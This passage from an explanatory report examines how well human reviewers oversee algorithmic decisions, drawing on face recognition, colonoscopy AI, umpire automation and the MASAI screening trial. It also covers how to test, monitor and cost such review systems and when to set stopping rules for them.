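Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. The volunteers judged pairs of photos without knowing what the algorithm had decided, so they could not have deferred to it. They mistook two strangers for the same person in 8.5% of the false matches from the most lenient range of settings and in 21% of those from the strictest. They also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches.

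The strict setting is still much safer overall. In 100 million comparisons between strangers, software that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 100,000 false matches, and at these rates reviewers would let through roughly 9,000. At the strict setting, the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, which produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would let through a little over 200. But reviewers stop only about 79% of the false matches at the strict setting, compared with 91% at the lenient one. A police force that tested its reviewers at a lenient setting would overestimate the share of false matches they would stop at a strict one.

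The share of false matches that reviewers missed also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who plans to have people check the results should therefore test each product with those people.

Accuracy also makes attention more expensive, according to a theoretical argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always catches the machine's error, and that the employer pays a bonus for every correct final decision. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only when the machine is wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least

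cost of a check / machine's error rate.

The payment is $10 per case if the machine errs 10% of the time, and $100 if it errs 1% of the time. The employer pays it on almost every case, because almost every decision is correct whether or not anyone checked it. Professional pride will keep some people checking for less, but the rising payment explains why an instruction to "review all outputs" tends to become less effective as a system improves.

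Machines that fail in predictable places are also preferable in Bastani and Cachon's model. If people know that a system misreads handwritten notes, they can concentrate on those and stop rereading the typed ones. Lack of time has a similar effect to lack of motivation. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

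### Seeded test cases

A seeded case contains a known error, and a manager adds the case to the normal workload to see whether the reviewer catches the error. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a hospital, the software must remove the seeded case before anyone acts on it.

Seeding reduces the payment problem. If one case in 20 is seeded, paying reviewers $20 for each seeded error they catch makes a check that costs them $1 worthwhile, however accurate the machine is. The rewards average $1 per case. This works only if reviewers can't tell which cases are seeded. The employer also has to penalise needless rejections, or reviewers could collect the rewards by rejecting everything.

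Seeding also measures how many errors people catch. If the true catch rate is c and the manager wants an estimate within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of seeded cases needed is about

n = 3.84 × c × (1 − c) / m².

| Expected catch rate | Cases for ±10 points | Cases for ±5 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

A reviewer who gets one seeded case a day would need about three months to reach 62 cases and a year to reach 246. Collecting 246 is practical for a team but not for judging one person. Waiting for real errors would take far longer, because if the machine errs in 1% of cases, someone would have to audit about 24,600 cases to find 246 errors.

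A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors could still be missing up to about 10% of such errors (3 divided by 30). The seeded errors also have to be as hard to catch as the real ones. The best source is the machine's own past mistakes, including those that reviewers missed at the time. If the manager invents obvious errors instead, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones.

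Existing records can reveal inattention without planting errors for reviewers to catch. If audits show that the machine is wrong in 4% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 0.3%, she is catching at most 0.3 / 4 = 7.5% of its errors, even if all her overrides are right.

### Does skill fade?

The most widely reported evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths, and their doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

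Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That is hard to explain by lost skill alone, unless the doctors had become less careful in both kinds of examination. The study is a good reason to monitor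 unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

Baseball offers a larger and more detailed test. During the trials of full automation, some minor-league umpires got every call from the machine and later had to go back to making the calls themselves. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, compared them with umpires who had never had this help, using data from more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023.

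Umpires' accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the machine. After they lost it, their accuracy was 2.0 points lower than before they had ever used it, which is about the difference between a typical umpire and one near the bottom of the ranking. The decline was 3.6 points in the first game back without it, 1.7 by the middle of the season and 1.0 at the end. The most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points. The least skilled lost 0.9, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

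Lack of practice may not explain all of this. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, and umpires who had the year off were only about 0.8 points less accurate in their first month back, compared with major-league umpires. Cho suggests that having the machine may have reduced umpires' incentive to practise. Accuracy fell less after short periods of help. In 2023, it fell by 0.3 points after one game with the machine and by about 1 point after two or three in a row.

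The umpires may have seen the ball as well as before but become used to a different strike zone. In July 2021, one of the leagues made the machine's zone wider and shorter than the official one, and an umpire who had spent months announcing its calls may have kept using that zone. But the same umpires also seemed to get worse at first base, where the strike zone doesn't matter. Teams asked for 44% more replay reviews of their calls there, and all the increase came from calls that replay overturned. The samples were fairly small, with only 11 umpires in 2021 and 41 in 2022 working more than ten games with the machine.

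One advantage of review over automation is that people keep practising. Under baseball's challenge system, for example, umpires still call every pitch. People may also learn from review, as clinicians using AI Consult seemed to when fewer of their first entries triggered red alerts. Penda could test whether those clinicians had learned to treat patients better or had come to depend on the alerts. It could switch the tool to silent logging for a random group of them for a few weeks and see whether their first entries got worse.

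### A working routine

Staff should regularly do some work without the machine, and the umpires' results suggest avoiding long periods of working with it. If the machine prevents serious harm, switching it off for real patients may be wrong. Doctors can instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, or decide real cases unaided and have the machine check their decisions before anyone acts on them.

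People also need to know what happened to their decisions. After each reversal, the system can show the person her initial decision, the fact or rule that changed it and, where possible, the outcome. It should also show her some decisions that it flagged but that a later check found to be right. Otherwise, she may learn only to avoid whatever the system reverses, as the tennis umpires seem to have done.

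The reviewer also needs real authority to disagree. If accepting the machine's answer takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a manager's signature, most people will accept it on a busy day. It is sensible to require a reason for disagreeing in serious cases, but giving one shouldn't take much longer than giving a reason for agreeing.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes ways to tell whether human oversight is working. Most of the measures below come from it. They are reasonable but have not been tested as standards.

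| What people need | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Errors caught on test cases without the machine | The rate falls from one quarter to the next |
| Independence | Share of decisions recorded before the machine's output appears | Many records are missing or blank |
| Attention | Share of seeded errors caught | Reviewers catch obvious errors but miss realistic ones |
| Time | Typical review time, compared with how long a careful check takes | Reviews take seconds when a check takes minutes |
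| Authority | Overrides of the machine, compared with its known error rate | The machine errs regularly and nobody disagrees |

### When the person adds nothing

Some people will still make the final decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues estimated that nine judges in ten did so when they overrode the algorithm. An organisation can check its own staff with three figures. Let p be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. On yes-or-no decisions, having the person check the machine changes accuracy by

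pc − (1 − p)f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. If the machine errs 5% of the time, she adds 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. If a new version errs only 2% of the time and both her rates stay the same, she corrects 1.0 percentage point of errors but introduces almost 2.0, so she makes the system less accurate.

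That may still be acceptable if the errors she corrects are more harmful than the ones she introduces. In this example, they would have to be about twice as harmful for her to do as much good as harm. The organisation should also check whether she does better on some kinds of cases, because she could keep those and leave the rest to the machine.

If none of this helps, even after retraining and with enough time per case, the organisation should stop presenting the reviewer's approval as a safeguard. Openly letting the machine decide would at least make clear to patients or claimants that they are appealing a machine's decision. Ghanem argues that people are still needed to set the rules the machine applies, answer for the results and stop the system when it fails. These jobs don't require anyone to approve each case, so the time spent on approvals can go to hearing appeals and auditing a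 random sample of decisions.

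## Measuring whether the system works and is worth its cost

A designer can test a review system in three stages: silently on live cases, then with some decision-makers under review and others not, and continuously after launch. Few medical AI products reach the second stage. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three devices.

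### Silent running on live cases

A model that did well on old data can fail on new patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent test, which ran the model on live cases without showing clinicians its predictions. The researchers found that the live cases differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests.

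Silent trials often leave out the most useful check, comparing the model's output with what was actually wrong with the patient. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUROC, but far fewer made this comparison. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that no formal guidelines for these trials exist.

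For a review system, the silent log should record the person's decision, the machine's result and the action the machine would have taken. Experts who have seen neither answer can then determine the right answer for a random sample of cases, including some where the person and machine agreed, since both may be wrong. From this, the designer can work out how often people make each kind of mistake without review, how many alerts the system would raise per shift, and what share of correct decisions the machine would have reversed. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team used its silent phase to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

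The designer has to collect baseline figures before staff expect to be overruled. Baseball's umpires may have begun adjusting a season before the challenge system arrived, in which case a baseline from that season would already include part of the system's effect.

### Randomising people instead of cases

To measure the whole effect of a review system, the designer has to put some staff under review and leave others out of it. Sending a random half of cases to the machine misses part of the effect if staff don't know in advance which cases it will check. A claims handler who knows that any claim might be reviewed will decide all of them with that in mind, so her behaviour changes in both halves. Comparing the halves then measures only the value of the machine's corrections.

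Another reason to randomise staff rather than cases is that people learn from the tool. In the AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers because an officer who had the tool for one patient would apply what they had learned from it to the next.

Contamination, in which the comparison group gets some of the treatment, can still occur. In Kenya, officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could swap ideas, and a software error briefly gave the tool to some of the comparison group. Suppose review cuts initial mistakes from 20% to 15%, but colleagues who aren't under review get a quarter of that benefit. Their rate falls to 18.75%, the measured effect shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and the trial needs over 70% more cases to detect it. Randomising whole clinics reduces contamination but leaves fewer units to compare.

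An organisation that has decided to install the system everywhere can still randomise the order in which offices get it. If two randomly chosen offices start each month, the offices still waiting show what would have happened that month without review. A before-and-after comparison can't show this, which is the main weakness of the tennis evidence. The wait should last several months, because the umpires' shift towards "in" calls was gradual.

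### How many cases a rare outcome needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, a standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,316 per group and 4,632 in total.

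Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. The Kenyan planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the total to about 6,950, and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients brings it to 7,700. They set their target at 9,000, which left some margin.

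Smaller effects need far larger trials:

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed | Clinicians needed, at 90 patients each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2% to 1% | 7,700 | 86 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 | 400 |
| 2% to 1.8% | 244,000 | 2,700 |

Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians won't always help. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies a ρ of about 0.0056. At that ρ, 100 clinicians can't provide more information than about 17,800 unrelated patients would (100 / 0.0056), however many patients they see. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 21,600 unrelated patients.

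Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 in total. Detecting a modest difference in them would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial to that size.

A trial that measures initial mistakes costs much less because mistakes are common, so it needs fewer cases. By the same method, detecting a fall in the mistake rate from 20% to 15% takes about 3,000 cases. But AI Consult improved clinicians' notes without clearly making patients healthier, so a hospital that can only afford the smaller trial shouldn't present its result as a benefit to patients.

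### What the MASAI trial measured

Sweden's MASAI trial is a good model of how to choose an outcome. It randomised 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists saw the score as they read, so the software was giving advice and allocating work rather than reviewing finished decisions, but the trial's way of measuring results would suit a review system equally well.

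*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the simplest outcome, the number of cancers found, rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. In an early analysis of 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 60 early "in situ" cancers in the AI group and 38 in the other group (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

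The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These can turn up in any woman, including those nobody recalled for more tests, so the trial largely avoided the selective labels problem. The German safety-net study couldn't avoid that problem for its rejected alerts. Interval cancers are still an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some are new and fast-growing. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. Better reading can't prevent most of the others, which makes any improvement harder to detect.

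Because the AI saved so much work, the researchers asked whether it was at least not much worse. They decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the result:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
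| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row works out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the top of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the trial didn't establish that reduction, since the data are also consistent with an 18% increase.

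The 20% margin is a judgement about what saved labour is worth. At a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it allows about 35 more per 100,000. A review system that saves no labour should not get this allowance and should have to show an improvement.

MASAI randomised scans rather than radiologists, who rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. This made the comparison of the two procedures fair, but if working with the AI changed how radiologists read without it, both groups would have been affected and the comparison would not have shown the change. The trial also tested only one AI system with one type of X-ray machine in one country, and researchers haven't yet reported whether the system was worth its cost.

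### The investment calculation

Almog and colleagues show how to put a price on review, using Hawk-Eye. Their method needs five figures for each kind of mistake:

- E₀, the rate of initial mistakes without review
- E₁, the rate of initial mistakes with review
- c, the correction fraction
- w, the loss from a mistake that stays uncorrected
- k, the remedy cost of a mistake that review corrects

If initial mistakes of one kind occur at a rate of E₀ per decision and each costs w, they cost E₀w per decision without review. With review, a share c of them cost k each instead of w, so the average initial mistake costs (1 − c)w + ck.

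A buyer who assumes that people will decide exactly as before multiplies that average by the old mistake rate. The saving is then

E₀w − E₀[(1 − c)w + ck] = cE₀(w − k).

A buyer who has measured how people respond uses the new rate for the second term:

E₀w − E₁[(1 − c)w + ck].

In both cases, the buyer adds up the savings across all kinds of mistakes, and review is worth having if the total exceeds the cost of running it. For each kind of mistake, the savings in the two cases differ by (E₀ − E₁)[(1 − c)w + ck], so they are equal if people's behavior doesn't change.

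These are the figures per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line. The totals come from unrounded numbers.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial mistakes without review (E₀) | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Initial mistakes with review (E₁) | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Correction fraction (c) | 33.8% | 21.6% | |
| Mistakes left, if umpires had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
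| Mistakes left, with umpires' actual calls | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Suppose first that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and remedies are free. The fixed-decision estimate of the reduction from review is 13.88 − 10.20 = 3.68 mistakes per 100 calls. Including the umpires' response raises it to 13.88 − 9.02 = 4.86, which justifies spending about 32% more. Review corrected only 3.45 mistakes per 100 calls, and the rest of the reduction came from umpires making fewer initial mistakes. A trial that randomised individual calls would have measured only the 3.45.

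Almog and colleagues take Hawk-Eye's price as $50,000 per court per week and assume 625 close calls in that time, or $80 a call. For Hawk-Eye to be worth this price, each mistake has to cost at least $80 / 0.0368 = $2,174 if umpires' decisions are held fixed, or $80 / 0.0486 = $1,645 if their response to being reviewed is included.

The ordering can reverse, because umpires made more mistaken "in" calls under review. Compared with the fixed-decision estimate, their response left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. Writing w_in and w_out for the two losses, the response makes review less valuable when

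0.39 × w_in > 1.57 × w_out,

which happens once a mistaken "in" call costs roughly four times as much as a mistaken "out" call. Say that the losses are $4,000 and $400. Review then saves about $83 a call by the fixed-decision estimate and about $74 with the response. At $80 a call, the first buyer installs the system and the second doesn't.

The cost of correcting mistakes can matter just as much. If correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it alone, corrections are worth nothing, and the estimate that holds umpires' decisions fixed falls to zero. Hawk-Eye still has some value because umpires responded to it by making 1.42 fewer initial mistakes per 100 calls, but each mistake would have to cost about $5,650 for that reduction to cover Hawk-Eye's price.

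The 32% figure is less certain than it looks because it uses raw mistake rates, and after adjustment, the fall in initial mistakes could have been due to chance. A buyer with similar data should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values of E₁. If the two results lead to different decisions about whether to buy the system, the trial was too small to decide the question.

### When the machine makes mistakes too

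Almog and colleagues assume that review never turns a correct call into a wrong one. Suppose a less accurate machine wrongly reverses a share x of correct initial calls, and each reversal causes a loss of v. With review in place, 100 − 12.47 = 87.53 of every 100 initial calls were correct, so the saving per 100 calls falls by 87.53 × x × v.

With equal losses, free remedies and everything else as in tennis, the results per 100 decisions would be:

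| Right decisions wrongly reversed | New mistakes | Net saving if each costs the same as a human mistake | Net saving if each costs three times as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 3.99 | 2.24 |
| 2% | 1.75 | 3.11 | −0.39 |
| 6% | 5.25 | −0.39 | −10.89 |

Right decisions greatly outnumber wrong ones, so a machine that overturns just 2% of the right ones could do more harm than good, even if it were free. If Hawk-Eye had that error rate, and overturning a right decision did as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, each mistake would have to cost about $2,570 to justify the system's price, compared with $1,645 for a perfect machine.

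Wrongful reversals may well do more harm than ordinary mistakes. A patient whose doctor prescribed the right drug may have to wait while someone gets the system's refusal overturned, and the hospital pays for the appeal. A good appeals process lowers v, and reviewing only the decisions that people challenge lowers x.

### What to monitor after launch

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. The inputs to the calculation above are reasonable things to track, since each can change over time.

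| What to measure | Pattern to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes of each kind | One kind rises while the other falls | People are avoiding the decision that is more painful to have reversed |
| Mistakes left after correction | They rise while initial mistakes stay level | The machine is missing more, or fewer people are asking for review |
| Wrong overrides by the machine | They rise after an update or a change in the mix of cases | The model needs new silent tests |
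| Appeals by group | One group has as many wrong refusals as others but appeals less | Its members don't get the notice, understand it or have help to respond |
| Time to remedy | The typical wait is steady but the longest waits grow | Reviewers are putting off the hard cases |
| Skill without the machine | It falls while final accuracy holds up | People depend on the machine, and an outage would be dangerous |

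The number of reversals is weak evidence by itself of whether the system works, since it could fall because people are making fewer mistakes, the machine is catching fewer, or customers have given up challenging decisions. A monthly audit of randomly selected decisions can distinguish between these causes.

Once everyone is under review, nobody can observe E₀ any more. If initial mistakes fall over the next two years, better training might be the reason. An agency can keep a comparison by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of staff out of review for a few months at a time, while the machine keeps logging but doesn't intervene. Where that would put people at risk, the agency will have to accept a weaker estimate.

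### Setting the stopping rules in advance

People who have spent a year installing a system will find reasons to keep it, so they should write down beforehand which results would change its authority. MASAI's researchers decided in advance that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with a normal rate of about 5. The rate at the planned check was 6.1, and the trial continued.

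That check needed 80,000 women to be statistically reliable, so it could only reveal a problem late. If the detection rate in the AI group had been 3 per 1,000 women instead of 5, screening would have missed about 80 additional cancers among the group's 40,000 women by then. To catch a problem sooner, the researchers also monitored the overall recall rate, because radiologists who recall fewer women may be finding fewer cancers.

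An independent safety board reviewed the Kenyan trial's data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. A company or agency could give a similar group power over its review system, as long as the members don't answer to the manager who bought the system.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. Suppose a hospital lets a machine block drug orders, accepts that 10% of blocks will be wrong, and audits 100 random blocks a month. If the true rate stays at 10%, the audit will find 16 or more wrong blocks in about 4% of months, so the hospital has nearly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Acting only after two such months in a row cuts that chance to under 2%. If the true rate has doubled to 20%, the hospital still has about a 75% chance of noticing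 within the first two months.

Its written rules might then be:

- More authority: if audits find fewer than 5 wrong blocks in 100 for six months running, the hospital may add another drug to the list, after silent tests on that drug.
- Less authority: if audits find 16 or more in two successive months, the block becomes an alert that doctors can dismiss.
- Suspension: if a wrongful block seriously harms a patient, the machine stops blocking that day, and the safety group decides whether it can start again.
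- Retirement: if the yearly investment calculation shows a loss across the whole plausible range of its inputs, the hospital switches the system off.

The numbers are invented, and a hospital should set its own based on the harm from wrongful blocks and from missed errors. When a wrongful block is dangerous, taking away the system's authority should require less evidence than granting it. When the system's main job is to prevent deaths, as in the F-16, switching it off too readily is also dangerous, so doing so should require stronger evidence of failure.

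Each new version of the model has to be tested separately. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026, when the software it tested was several years old. Its researchers planned to store the mammograms, run later versions of the software on them, and compare the output with what happened to each woman. An insurer or a hospital can build a similar archive from its audited cases and test each update on it within days. The archive can't show how staff will respond to the new version, so the first months after an update need closer monitoring than usual.
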